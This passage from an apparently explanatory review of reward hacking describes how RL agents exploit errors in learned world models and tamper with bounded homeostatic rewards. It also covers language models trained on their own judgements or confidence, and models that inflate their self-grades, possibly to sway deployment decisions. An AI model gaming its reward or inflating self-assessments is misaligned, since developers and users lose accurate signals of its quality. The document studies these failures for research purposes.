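| Moves to a random position on each step | 102 | 101 |
| Stays in the corner | 493 | 493 |
| Stays at the faulty position | 2,100 | 100 |

On random play, the model is wrong by one step in about a hundred, so checking it against recorded games would hardly reveal the error. But training searches for the behavior with the highest score in the model, so the agent moves to the faulty position and stays there. Its predicted survival is then wrong by 2,000 steps, and it has given up a corner where it would have lasted five times as long. Taking the maximum of ten noisy guesses produces a similar overestimate, but here the agent also chooses to spend all its time where the guess is wrong. Unlike an agent with a delusion box, it doesn't need to know that its observations are false.

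Random errors do much less harm than errors that always favour the same position, which do not average out. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for one common policy-gradient method, reward noise that averages to zero leaves the direction of learning correct on average, and that using more imagined sequences reduces the effect of the noise.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that the problem is close to unavoidable. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks some pair of policies one way and reality ranks them the other way. If the agent can vary its policy continuously, a model that does not rank all policies equal must either rank them exactly as reality does or get some pair backwards, provided the policies really do differ in value. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions. It does not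 imply that the mistake is large, and the paper also derives a limit on its size. With rewards between 0 and 1, the model and reality cannot both prefer opposite policies by more than about

δ/(1 − γ)²

where δ is the largest error in the model's transition probabilities for any state and action. With δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 0.1, or 1% of the highest possible return of 10. With γ = 0.99, it is 10, or 10% of the highest possible return of 100. The actual mistake may be much smaller, but the limit depends on the model's worst error, which a low average error does not rule out.

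### Limiting the gain from errors

Adding randomness to the model reduces what the agent gains by exploiting a flaw in it. Suppose the model in the example moves the agent to a random position on half of all steps. The model then predicts 204 steps if the agent tries to stay at the faulty position and 169 if it tries to stay in the corner. The agent still makes the wrong choice, but that choice's predicted advantage falls from more than 1,600 steps to 35. More randomness would shrink the advantage further but also leave the agent less to learn.

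A second defence is to keep imagined sequences short. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) started each sequence from a state the agent had really reached and continued it for only a few steps. On a simulated hopping robot, the best schedule lengthened the sequences from 1 step to 15 during training, but single steps kept much of the benefit. Sequences of 200 steps did worse, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate to learn from. On a four-legged robot called Ant, the method did as well after 300,000 real steps as a standard method without a model did after 3 million. The hopping robot's returns in the model closely tracked its real returns, so Janner and colleagues found no sign that the agent was exploiting the model's errors in that task. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports a similarly close match on one task and suggests that the reason is its short predictions,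 which the agent renews at every real step.

Short imagined sequences alone would not correct the agent's error in the example. If its value function learns from imagined steps, bootstrapping links them, because each step at the faulty position leads to another safe step there. The agent needs real experience to correct the error. Janner and colleagues' agent kept acting in the real environment and retraining its models on the results, so it would have gone to the faulty position, died there at the usual rate, and collected the data to fix the error. The mix of real and imagined data also matters. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) reports that, for two simulated bodies learning to stand, a larger share of imagined data in each training batch gave worse final policies.

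When no new real experience is available, designers can penalise the agent for going where the model is unreliable. They train several models and subtract their disagreement from the predicted reward:

r = predicted reward − λ·disagreement

This is the weighted sum with a negative weight on the internal reward. Some of the curiosity methods that Latyshev and Panov review give the same disagreement a positive weight, to send the agent towards places it cannot yet predict. That suits an agent collecting real data, because its visits will improve the model, but a negative weight is better for an agent that can only practise in the model it has. A 2020 method, MOReL, goes further than a penalty by ending the simulated run when the agent reaches a situation the models disagree about.

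The penalty fails wherever all the models share a mistake. In the example, if every model learned from the same recordings and predicted no danger at the faulty position, the penalty there would be zero. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses a similar penalty for robots, and Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested it on data from a walking robot. The models' disagreement ranked the errors well, with a correlation of 0.90 over 100 predicted steps, but greatly understated their size. Only 4.6% of the errors fell within one standard deviation, compared with 68% for an accurate estimate. One reason is that the five predictors share most of one network. Another is that each receives the group's average prediction as its next input, so their differences do not build up over time as the real error does. A larger λ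 could correct a constant underestimate, but this one grows with the length of the sequence. Singh trained no policy, so the effect on a robot's behaviour is unknown.

### How much real experience is still needed

Ha and Schmidhuber needed only one round of random play because their task was simple. For harder games, they proposed a loop in which the agent returns to the real environment, collects new data, and improves the model before practising again. A random player never reaches most of a difficult game, so a model trained only on its recordings has no data on the rest.

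A large enough collection of recordings can replace the loop. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a Minecraft agent that improved its policy entirely inside a model trained on 2,541 hours of human play. The practice carried over to the real game, where Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long games, compared with 11% for an agent that started from Google's Gemma 3 model and only imitated the same players. Dreamer 4 also found diamonds in 0.7% of games, the first agent to do so from recorded data alone.

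Two precautions probably helped. The training penalised the policy for moving away from a frozen copy that imitated the human players, which kept it near situations like those the model was trained on. Hafner and colleagues also gave the policy extra recordings of players succeeding, but kept these out of the model's training on how the game works, because a model trained mostly on success will predict success too often, a problem they call "optimistic generations".

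Robot builders face the same problem, because human demonstrations mostly show a task going well. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) instead let a robot play with objects unsupervised for up to eight hours at a time, so that their video model also learned from missed grasps, slips and collisions. Training in that model improved the robot's real-world success rate by up to 65%.

Even good recordings go out of date as the policy changes. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains that a fixed simulator fails most often on the states that a changed policy visits. It describes World-VLA-Loop, a robot-training system that feeds the new policy's attempts back into the model.

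Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, measured the effect in a battle game between two teams of five heroes. The policy learned only from imagined games, and Kieto tested it in real ones against the game's built-in policy. Kieto continuously retrained the model on the policy's latest real games, but training still collapsed repeatedly. The policy rose to about 30 wins in 60 real games, then fell to between 0 and 8 within four to six updates. No measure taken inside the model, including the reward, tracked the fall. The model gave too much reward for safe play, and the policy was learning to avoid fights.

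Kieto then penalised the policy for moving away from the version that had won most often in the real game, and removed the penalty for dying. The next run never had to be restarted. The policy won 33.7% of real games before the continuous retraining, 53.0% with it, and 70.2% after these two changes. These figures cover only one side of the map. From the other side, the policy won no games, and its opponent also won none from that side when it played against itself.

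A separate experiment isolated the value of the new data. Kieto trained the same starting policy, which won 53% of its games, in two frozen models, one trained with the policy's recent games and one without. The policy's win rate rose to 58.2% after training in the first model and fell to 49.0% after training in the second. The second model had predicted the right number of tower falls on its own training games, but 1.79 times the actual number on the policy's games.

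The continuous training used about 46,000 real games, most of them to decide which version of the policy to keep. *Physical AI* (2026) notes more generally that testing a policy trained in imagination still requires real or held-out experience.

Even after retraining improved the model, heroes in it died only 0.42 times as often as in the real game. The final policy took heavy risks in real games, losing 3.3 heroes for each one it killed. Kieto attributes this risk-taking to the policy learning from the model's mistakes, but has not tested that explanation by correcting the death rate and training again.

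## An agent that could satisfy its own needs

The agents that stayed with the button or the noisy television had an endless supply of internal reward. Fixing the total would end that supply, and some researchers have proposed goals of this kind as safer for AI. Pihlakas (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, argues that bounded objectives lower the stakes of optimisation and so reduce "the incentives for extreme actions". *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* similarly argues that an agent with goals it can easily satisfy has little reason to seek power.

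In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether a bounded reward is also safe from tampering. Nearly all the agents that could tamper with it failed to learn their task, although they would have received more reward by solving it.

### Reward as the relief of a need

The reward in the experiment comes from a theory of animal motivation. The psychologist Clark Hull proposed in 1943 that animals act to reduce drives such as hunger. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) describes how later researchers turned Hull's drives into rewards for learning agents. In the version by Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, the drive D is the distance between the body's present state and its ideal state, and the reward for an event is the fall in D:

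reward = D(before) − D(after)

If hunger is 9 and a meal lowers it to 4, the meal gives a reward of 5. If hunger then rises back to 9, the reward is −5.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with a discount factor below 1, the behaviour that collects the most reward also keeps the discounted sum of drives lowest. Without discounting, only the drives at the start and end count, so an animal that starved all day and ate at night would do as well as one that ate in the morning.

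The proof also assumes that the animal judges correctly how much an outcome will relieve it. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals seek out saccharin because its sweet taste makes them overestimate its food value. To model overeating, they add a constant to the reward for each very tasty meal. No later loss cancels this constant, and their simulated agent keeps eating past its ideal state. Metoyer's agents could reset their needs directly.

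### Three needs and a reset

Metoyer used two small grid worlds. In DoorKey the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor it must pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The agent receives external reward only on success, and the reward is slightly larger for a quick solution. Solving DoorKey in 17 steps, the median length of the shortest solution, earns a reward of 0.976.

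The agent has three needs: to explore, to grasp and to open. Each is a number between 0 and 1 that starts every episode at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount per step. A view that the agent has not yet seen in the episode lowers the first need by 0.1. Picking up the key lowers the second by 1, which empties it, and opening the door does the same for the third. The drive is

D = explore² + grasp² + open²

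D starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The internal reward is the amount D falls on each step, and the agent trains on r_ext + β·r_int with β = 1.

Suppose the needs grow by 1/160 per step. If the agent picks up the key at once, it gains a reward of about 0.24. If it drops the key and picks it up again ten steps later, the grasping need has grown back only to 0.0625, so relieving it gives a reward of 0.004. The reward shrinks with repetition and recovers as the need grows. The agent gains nothing overall by repeating the cycle, because the need's growth between pickups reduces the total reward by as much as the relief adds.

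In some runs, Metoyer changed the grid worlds' "done" action, which normally does nothing, so that it set all three needs to 0. An agent that takes this action on the first step collects 0.75 without moving. Everitt and colleagues would call this tampering with the input of the reward function, because the formula stays the same but the needs it uses no longer reflect what the agent has done.

### The most that tampering can earn

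The internal reward has a ceiling, and Metoyer derives it with the same kind of cancellation that makes some shaping rewards safe. Over three steps, the discounted internal return is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) = D₀ − (1 − γ)D₁ − γ(1 − γ)D₂ − γ²D₃

A drive is a sum of squares, so it is never negative, and the terms after D₀ cannot raise the total. No policy can therefore collect more than the starting drive of 0.75, however long the episode. Pressing the button does not raise this limit, because it only sets the next drive to 0, the lowest possible value.

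An episode that ends without success earns no external reward, so its total is at most 0.75. If some way of solving the task earns more than that, the best policy must solve it. A solution is not guaranteed to earn more, because the agent's needs grow while it walks to the goal, which lowers its internal return. Metoyer therefore found the shortest solution to each of 200 random layouts per task and added up its rewards with γ = 0.99.

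At the growth rates where agents could tamper, the shortest solution earned at least 1.187 on every DoorKey layout and at least 1.540 on every KeyCorridor layout. Adding one or two presses raised these minimums to 1.462 and 1.558. The best policy therefore presses the button once or twice and still solves the task. The presses add little to the return, however. On a smaller grid where Metoyer could compute the best policy exactly, they added 0.012 at a growth rate of 1/160 and 0.048 at 1/40.

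The ceiling was a closer match when needs grew very fast. At a rate of 1/20, where no agent could tamper, the shortest solution earned 0.75 or less on 35 of the 200 DoorKey layouts. A solution in which the agent dropped the key once and picked it up again earned more than the ceiling on all of them.

Metoyer made these checks after the experiments, and they assume a player who can see the whole grid, but the agent sees only a 7×7 area. The limited view probably matters little in DoorKey, because trained agents without the tamper action solved it in about 20 steps, close to the minimum.

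### What the agents learned

Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, for 2 million steps per run. PPO estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. An optional step, advantage normalisation, rescales these estimates to a standard size within each small batch of experience. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes over the last tenth of training. Each entry in the table is out of 20 runs.

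| Task | Growth per step | Normalisation | Task reward only | With internal reward | With internal reward and tamper action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | on | 11 | 20 | 1 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | off | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | on | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | off | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | on | 20 | 20 | 0 |

(Agents trained on the task reward alone have no needs, so the same runs appear at both growth rates.)

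Across the four DoorKey settings, the agents solved 71 of 80 runs without the tamper action and 2 of 80 with it. In the first row, they solved 11 runs with no internal reward, 20 with the internal reward, and 1 with both the internal reward and the tamper action.

The tampering agents' choices were close to random, unlike those of the rats that pressed a pedal thousands of times an hour. Metoyer measured this with entropy, which is 1.946 for an agent that picks among seven actions with equal probability. The median was between 1.84 and 1.94 in the four DoorKey settings with tampering, and between 0.07 and 1.14 without it. A fully random agent presses the button on 14% of steps. The tampering agents pressed it on 6% or 10% of steps when needs grew slowly, depending on the normalisation, and on 27% or 19% when needs grew fast.

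These agents picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17% of them, and usually wandered until time ran out. Their needs stayed low. When Metoyer replayed the trained policies, they collected 93 to 96% of the maximum internal reward, but their total return was less than half that of the best solutions.

Metoyer calls this wireheading, but the paper's more cautious wording, that PPO failed to learn the task and its policy stayed diffuse, fits the evidence better. Although the agents did act on their own reward signal, they pressed the button less often than chance, so they were hardly pursuing it.

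### A sound objective and a failed learner

The usual argument about tampering is about what the best policy would do. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper if it can tamper and doing so raises its observed reward. The delusion box and the noisy television fit this argument, since using them can be the best choice under the agent's reward.

In Metoyer's tasks, an optimal agent would press once or twice and then finish the task. The objective was sound, but the learning algorithm failed to optimise it. A more capable learner would presumably have done better, whereas in arguments about tampering, more capable learners are usually the greater worry.

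Metoyer offers an explanation but stresses that it is untested. A random agent presses the button about 91 times in a 640-step episode. Those presses alone probably keep its needs low and earn most of the 0.75, so learning the task would add little internal reward. The agent only has to learn when to press. In the two settings with normalisation, agents pressed more often than chance early in training, on 25% and 71% of steps, before settling at 6% and 27%.

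The button also weakens the guidance from the internal reward. Without the button, the first key gives a gain of 0.25 in the grasping need alone. Ten steps after a press, at a growth rate of 1/160, that gain is 0.004. Losing this guidance should only have brought the agents down to the level of those trained on the task reward alone, which solved 11 of 20 runs, but they did much worse.

Metoyer suggests that normalisation accounts for the rest. Each press brings immediate relief, while a near-random agent rarely reaches the goal. The frequent small rewards would set the scale for each batch and crowd out the rare large one. The experiment cannot confirm this, because without normalisation even agents trained on the task reward alone solved no runs.

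Other evidence fits an agent that never learned the task rather than one that learned it and then abandoned it. Of the 80 tampering agents in DoorKey, 79 reached the goal at least once, half of them within about 27,000 steps. Of these, 77 failed in the end, and only 7 of the 77 had shown a clear rise in success before declining.

All of these results come from a single configuration of PPO. Metoyer did not vary the algorithm's small incentive to keep the policy random, which could matter a great deal for agents that ended up almost fully random. The learning rate and network size also stayed fixed, and both tasks are small grids. One author ran and analysed all the experiments, and nobody has yet repeated them with a different algorithm.

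### Charging for the button

Metoyer then subtracted a price from the external reward for every press, in DoorKey with slow growth and normalisation on.

| Price per press | Runs solved (of 20) | Share of steps spent pressing | Median episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% | 635 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% | 627 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% | 35 |
| 1 | 20 | 0% | 22 |

The size of the reward for a typical press helps explain the jump. With no penalty for pressing, the agents pressed about once every 16 steps. At a growth rate of 1/160, each need reaches 0.1 in that time, so the next press gives a reward of 3 × 0.1² = 0.03. A penalty of 0.01 still leaves a net gain, but with a penalty of 0.1 the net reward is negative. To offset the larger penalty, the agent would have to wait about 30 steps between presses, which is longer than it takes to solve the task.

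On the small grid, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty reaches about 0.011. At 0.01, the best policy would press once at the start and then solve the task, but PPO kept pressing and failed in 17 of 20 runs. The threshold in DoorKey may be somewhat higher, because the small grid doesn't require exploration. Metoyer tested no penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so the lowest one that works is unknown.

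Tampering still did some harm when it carried a penalty of 0.1. Seven of the 20 agents still used the tamper action at least once per episode, and learning was slower. Average success over all of training was 0.60, compared with 0.90 for agents without the tamper action.

The remedy also requires the designer to know which action does the tampering. A designer who knows that can often remove the action, as Lenat did by moving Eurisko's reward code out of reach. A penalty is more useful when the action also has a legitimate purpose and must stay available.

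### The weight, and agents that kept picking up the key

Metoyer varied the internal weight β only in runs without the tamper action, so the study does not show whether a smaller β would have rescued the tampering agents. It does show how β affected another exploit, which Metoyer calls farming. Some DoorKey agents repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again to relieve the need to grasp.

Farming became more common as needs grew faster. With normalisation on, no agent farmed at a growth rate of 1/160, 9 of 20 did at 1/40, and 18 of 20 did at 1/30. At 1/40, raising β from 0.5 to 1 to 2 increased the number of farmers from 6 to 9 to 12 out of 20. Without normalisation, no agent farmed at any of the three weights, and all 60 solved the task. But agents given only the task reward failed to learn without normalisation, so turning it off is not a general fix. When Metoyer replaced the internal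 reward with a fixed bonus for every event, which has no ceiling, all 20 agents farmed even without normalisation, picking up the key about 297 times per episode.

The agent would have received a much higher internal return from solving the task than from farming the bounded reward. While it relieved one need, the other two rose close to their maximum, and at a growth rate of 1/20 its internal return fell to between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode.

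This bears on a stronger claim by Pihlakas, who designed grid-world tests in which agents have several needs and lose points for too much food as well as too little. Pihlakas says the scoring should make these tests impossible to game, because plenty of one thing does not make up for a lack of another. Metoyer's reward has the same property, although it does not punish excess. Many agents still farmed under that reward, even though it made farming unprofitable.

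The experiment does not refute the narrower claim that bounded goals reduce the incentive for extreme actions. The tampering agents took no extreme actions. They failed because they wandered around a small room with their needs met and did nothing useful.

Metoyer also tested how well the needs encouraged exploration. An agent with only the need to explore solved 11 of 20 runs at the slowest growth rate and none at 1/160, while an agent with an ordinary novelty bonus solved 17. Most of the benefit of the full reward seems to have come from its rewards for the key and the door. The designer chose these two events because they lead to the goal, so the full reward worked largely as a shaping reward.

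### Nine predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each main round of training, a practice called pre-registration. Of the 23 hypotheses, 14 held up and 9 did not:

| Hypothesis | What happened |
|---|---|
| A formula combining growth, discount and β predicts how many agents farm | Lowering the discount factor to 0.95 should have left at most 2 farmers in 10, but 7 farmed, as many as before |
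| Agents paid only once per event do not farm | The scoring rule labelled all 10 as farmers, although replays showed them dragging out episodes, not repeating events |
| Agents farm because they discover it before the goal | Starting them near the goal early in training made no difference (10 of 20 farmed, against 9) |
| A larger β increases farming, and normalisation removes this effect | Without normalisation, nobody farmed at any β |
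| Needs that grow back make agents learn faster | Agents whose needs never grew learned slightly faster |
| Normalisation makes repeated pressing more common | Every tampering agent pressed repeatedly, with or without it |
| At a price of 0.1, agents keep pressing and fail | All 20 solved the task |
| Farming also appears in KeyCorridor | It appeared early in training, and almost every agent gave it up |
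| Tampering agents partly learn the task and then lose it | Only 7 of 77 did |

Two of these failures came from the measurements. The rule for farming was more than five repeated events per episode, which an agent that has learned nothing can exceed because its episodes are long. The label for tampering has the same flaw, so the share of steps spent pressing is the better measure. Metoyer revised the farming rule and reported the errors, along with 13 corrections in all.

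The pre-registration is weaker because its dates are the author's own, with no outside record to confirm them. Metoyer published digital fingerprints of the prediction files for the last three rounds, but these only let readers check that the files match. A bug also kept the program from registering door openings during the first episode in each of 16 parallel copies of the task. Metoyer cannot say how much this affected training, but it does not affect the ceiling of 0.75, which holds for any sequence of events.

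## Language models that grade their own work

The tamper action in Metoyer's grid worlds did nothing except raise the agent's reward. A language model that grades its own answers can raise its reward in a similar way, but its developers allow this deliberately because other grades are hard to get. People are slow to compare answers, and automatic checkers exist only for tasks such as arithmetic and programming. Motif had already turned a language model's judgements into a reward, but for a separate agent that played NetHack. Other researchers used a language model's judgements to train the model itself.

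### A model as its own judge

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started with Meta's Llama 2 70B. They trained it on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 sample gradings that agreed with human rankings. They then ran this loop twice:

1. A fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer out of 5, three times over, and the program averages the scores.
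4. Training makes the highest-scoring answer more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely.

This gave three versions of the model, counting the one before the loop. GPT-4 judged their answers better than GPT-4 Turbo's 9.9%, 15.4% and 20.4% of the time. The model also became a better grader, although it saw no new sample gradings. Its agreement with people about which of two answers was better rose from 78.7% to 81.7%.

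The loop has some protection against inflated grades because training rewards the model's answers, not its grading. If the model gave every answer a 5, every pair would tie, and the model would learn nothing because the loop discards ties.

The answers can still drift towards whatever the judge overrates. Their average length more than doubled over the three versions, and judges often rate longer answers higher. GPT-4 may share that preference, though Yuan and colleagues' own blind comparison of answers to 50 prompts showed the same trend as GPT-4's judgements. They ran only three versions and left open whether reward hacking would appear later. They also used another company's model, Claude 2, to decide when to stop each round of training, so the process did not rely entirely on the model's own judgement.

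Gains in mathematics were small, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% between the first and third versions. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also reports that such methods do poorly in mathematics. Yuan and colleagues suggest that their method mainly helps a model use what it already knows.

### Confidence as the reward

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, left out the judging step. Their method, Intuitor, rewards a model for being certain of what it writes. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each point it assigns a probability p to every token in its vocabulary. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from being equal:

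self-certainty = −(1/V)·Σ log(V·p)

The sum runs over all V tokens in the vocabulary. An answer's reward is its average self-certainty per token.

If the vocabulary had only four tokens, equal probabilities would score 0. Probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 would score 2.1, and 0.9997, 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.0001 would score 5.5. The score has no upper limit, and it is calculated without checking whether the answer is right. Intuitor relies on the observation that models tend to be less certain about things they do not know.

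For each maths problem, the model writes seven answers, and training favours those with above-average certainty. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, this way on 7,500 problems. They trained another copy with the same settings but rewarded it for matching the correct answer.

| Test | Before training | Reward for correct answers | Reward for confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
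| GSM8K (school maths) | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 23.6% | 34.1% | 41.6% |

The copy rewarded for its own confidence did almost as well in mathematics as the copy rewarded for correct answers, and better in programming, which neither had practised. Some of the gains from training on confidence may come from learning to write an orderly answer. Before training, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, often repeated nonsense and solved 0.2% of the GSM8K problems. After 58 training steps with its own confidence as the reward, it solved 71.1%. It is unlikely to have learned school mathematics from that training.

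Zhao and colleagues also compared scoring by a frozen copy of the original model with scoring by the model in training. With the frozen copy, training went wrong after about 100 steps. The model had learned to add a second, already solved problem to the end of each answer, which raised the reward because the reward is an average over tokens and the added text was easy. The answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the model in training scored its own answers, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that a scorer that changes with the model prevents this kind of exploitation. With value functions, by contrast, a frozen copy steadies the training.

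The protection was incomplete even in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. The larger Qwen2.5-7B tended to start on an unrelated problem after solving the one it was given, and training on its current confidence made this worse. They stopped this behavior by simplifying the instructions, lowering the learning rate and sampling more answers per problem.

### Confidence without accuracy

Longer training gave worse results. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor's reward. Between steps 30 and 80, its average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5, while its accuracy on separate problems fell from 73.4% to zero. In one example, a late version of the model listed the divisors of 284 and checked them repeatedly but left out 142, although it had worked out that 284/2 = 142 earlier in the same answer. Its self-certainty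 was higher than the best earlier version's.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared five internal rewards on about 17,000 maths problems. Four measured confidence, and the fifth, majority voting, gave 1 to every answer that matched the most common answer in its group. All five helped at first and then did harm. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. Two rewards for low entropy (concentrated probabilities) led to repetition, which is easy to predict. Self-certainty and majority voting failed more slowly. Even after extensive tuning of the training settings, the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

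They explain this by what they call sharpening, in which the reward amplifies the model's initial preference, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to a question 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time, and other answers the rest of the time. Majority voting rewards the wrong answer. If each round of training doubles the odds of the majority answer, its share rises from 40% to 57%, then 73%, and reaches 96% after five rounds, while the right answer's share falls to about 3%. If the right answer had started at 40%, the same process would have made the model almost always correct.

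He and colleagues prove that a policy trained by majority voting converges on the initial majority answer if the majority never changes and each update strengthens it. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a related loop, in which a model's reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it gives that answer. Each round that reaches its training target squares the ratio between the probabilities of two answers. A preference of 60 to 40 becomes 69 to 31, then 84 to 16, then 96 to 4.

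Using a confidence reward, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 problems. For 3 of them, training changed whether the model's most likely answer was correct. For the other 22, it made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether or not that answer was right.

Common safeguards only delay the collapse. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports that, on programming tasks, a penalty for moving away from the original model slowed the growth of self-certainty but did not prevent performance from declining. Sampling 16 answers per problem made self-certainty rise faster, and performance ended up similarly poor for every number of samples tested.

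Lu and colleagues had more success by making the reward harder to earn. Their method, SIF, sorts each answer's tokens by certainty and divides the sorted list into ten overlapping windows. One answer beats another only if its average certainty is higher in at least eight of the windows, so a few very confident passages can no longer make a weak answer win. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the other eligible answers to the same question, and 0 otherwise. SIF ignores short answers and skips any question whose answers all earn the same reward.

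In one comparison, Intuitor's accuracy fell by 7.0 percentage points from its peak to the end of training, while SIF's fell by 0.7. Across 12 tests of mathematics and science, the final SIF version of Qwen3-1.7B averaged 45.3%, against 43.5% for the best Intuitor version and 43.8% for a model trained on correct answers. For Llama-3.2-3B, training on correct answers did better than SIF, with 27.6% against 26.2%. SIF rewards confidence alone, so it cannot correct a model that is consistently sure of something false. Some SIF runs lasted only 80 steps, while He and colleagues' most stable runs failed at 1,000.

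### When the grade itself earns the reward

In all of these methods the model has to change its answers to raise its reward. Africa and Ting tested a more direct route, in which the model writes an answer, writes a grade for it between 0 and 1, and receives that grade as its reward. They first prove a lemma for an agent whose reward on each step lies between 0 and 1. It makes three assumptions:

- some action manipulates the measurement and brings the full reward of 1;
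- this action is available in every situation;
- honest work brings at most r_task on average, where r_task is less than 1.

Taking the manipulating action forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can do better. An agent that works honestly for one step, and behaves as well as possible afterwards, gets at most

r_task + γ/(1 − γ)

Since 1/(1 − γ) equals 1 + γ/(1 − γ), one step of honest work lowers the agent's return by at least 1 − r_task. With r_task = 0.8 and γ = 0.9, manipulation is worth 10, and one honest step lowers that to at most 9.8. This minimum loss is the same for every discount factor because it comes from the current step's reward, which is not discounted.

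For the self-grading model, the manipulating action is to write a grade of 1. Africa and Ting correctly conclude that this earns more than an honest grade. But the model also chooses its answer, and a good answer earns exactly as much as nonsense when both get a grade of 1. The lemma therefore predicts inflated grades but not the quality of the answers.

Africa and Ting trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. The models had to decide whether a film review was positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. An automatic measure called ROUGE scored the summaries by how far their wording overlapped with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds on 100 examples, under one of three conditions:

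| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | Outside score |
| Honest | Yes | Outside score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | Its own grade |

On summarisation, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while its outside score was about 0.05. In the Control condition both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured inflation as the average grade minus the average outside score. Inflation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when the grade had no effect. Both conditions used the same prompts, so the difference of 0.37 comes from rewarding the grade. Some of the 0.55 may come from using ROUGE as the outside score, since a good summary can share few words with the reference and score low.

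On film reviews, inflation in the Selfgrade condition was only about 0.20. In the Honest condition it was close to zero or negative for both reviews and arithmetic. Africa and Ting suggest that models inflate their grades more on ambiguous tasks. Easy tasks also leave less room for inflation, because the average grade cannot exceed 1. A model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly cannot inflate its average grade by more than 0.20, even if it always gives itself the top grade.

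Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades too, but still answered about 75% of the problems correctly. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward. In this condition, however, a correct answer earned nothing extra. Mistral may instead have kept its arithmetic skill because training compares each reward with a running average of earlier ones. Once nearly every grade is 1, the reward equals the average and training stops changing the model, so it keeps whatever ability it still has.

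These models are small, and writing a high number is the simplest form of manipulation. Africa and Ting add that keeping the grade out of the reward may not be enough for more capable models, which could inflate their grades to influence whether their developers deploy them.

### Mixing the grade with an outside score

A developer might hope to make self-grading safe by giving it a small weight. Let e be the outside score for an answer, g the model's own grade, and λ the weight on the grade:

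reward = (1 − λ)·e + λ·g

This is the usual weighted sum with β = λ/(1 − λ). Suppose λ is 0.1 and the answer deserves 0.2. An accurate grade gives a total reward of 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.20, while a grade of 1 gives 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.28. Raising the grade g never lowers the external reward e, so the top grade earns the most reward for every λ above 0.

The model still has an incentive to do the task. With g fixed at 1, the reward is (1 − λ)·e + λ, which rises with e whenever λ is below 1. If a better answer raises e from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward rises from 0.28 to 0.55. The best answer is the same as it would be without the grade. The novelty button was more dangerous because every press delayed the goal, whereas writing a high grade does not make the answer worse.

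A large λ can still interfere with learning. At λ = 0.9, the same improvement in the answer adds only 0.03 to the reward, while raising the grade from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.45. Until the grades settle at 1, they would largely determine which responses training favours, and the model could lose skills.

The weight λ on the self-grade matters more when the model has to grade its answer by fixed instructions and cannot write down any grade it likes, because it may then need a different answer to get a higher grade. Suppose a plain answer has an outside score of 0.8 and a self-grade of 0.6, and a long, impressive one has 0.5 and 1. The plain answer earns 0.8 − 0.2λ and the impressive one 0.5 + 0.5λ, so the impressive one wins once λ exceeds 0.43. A small weight protects performance on the task here too, but the self-grades would still be too high to tell a user which answers to trust.

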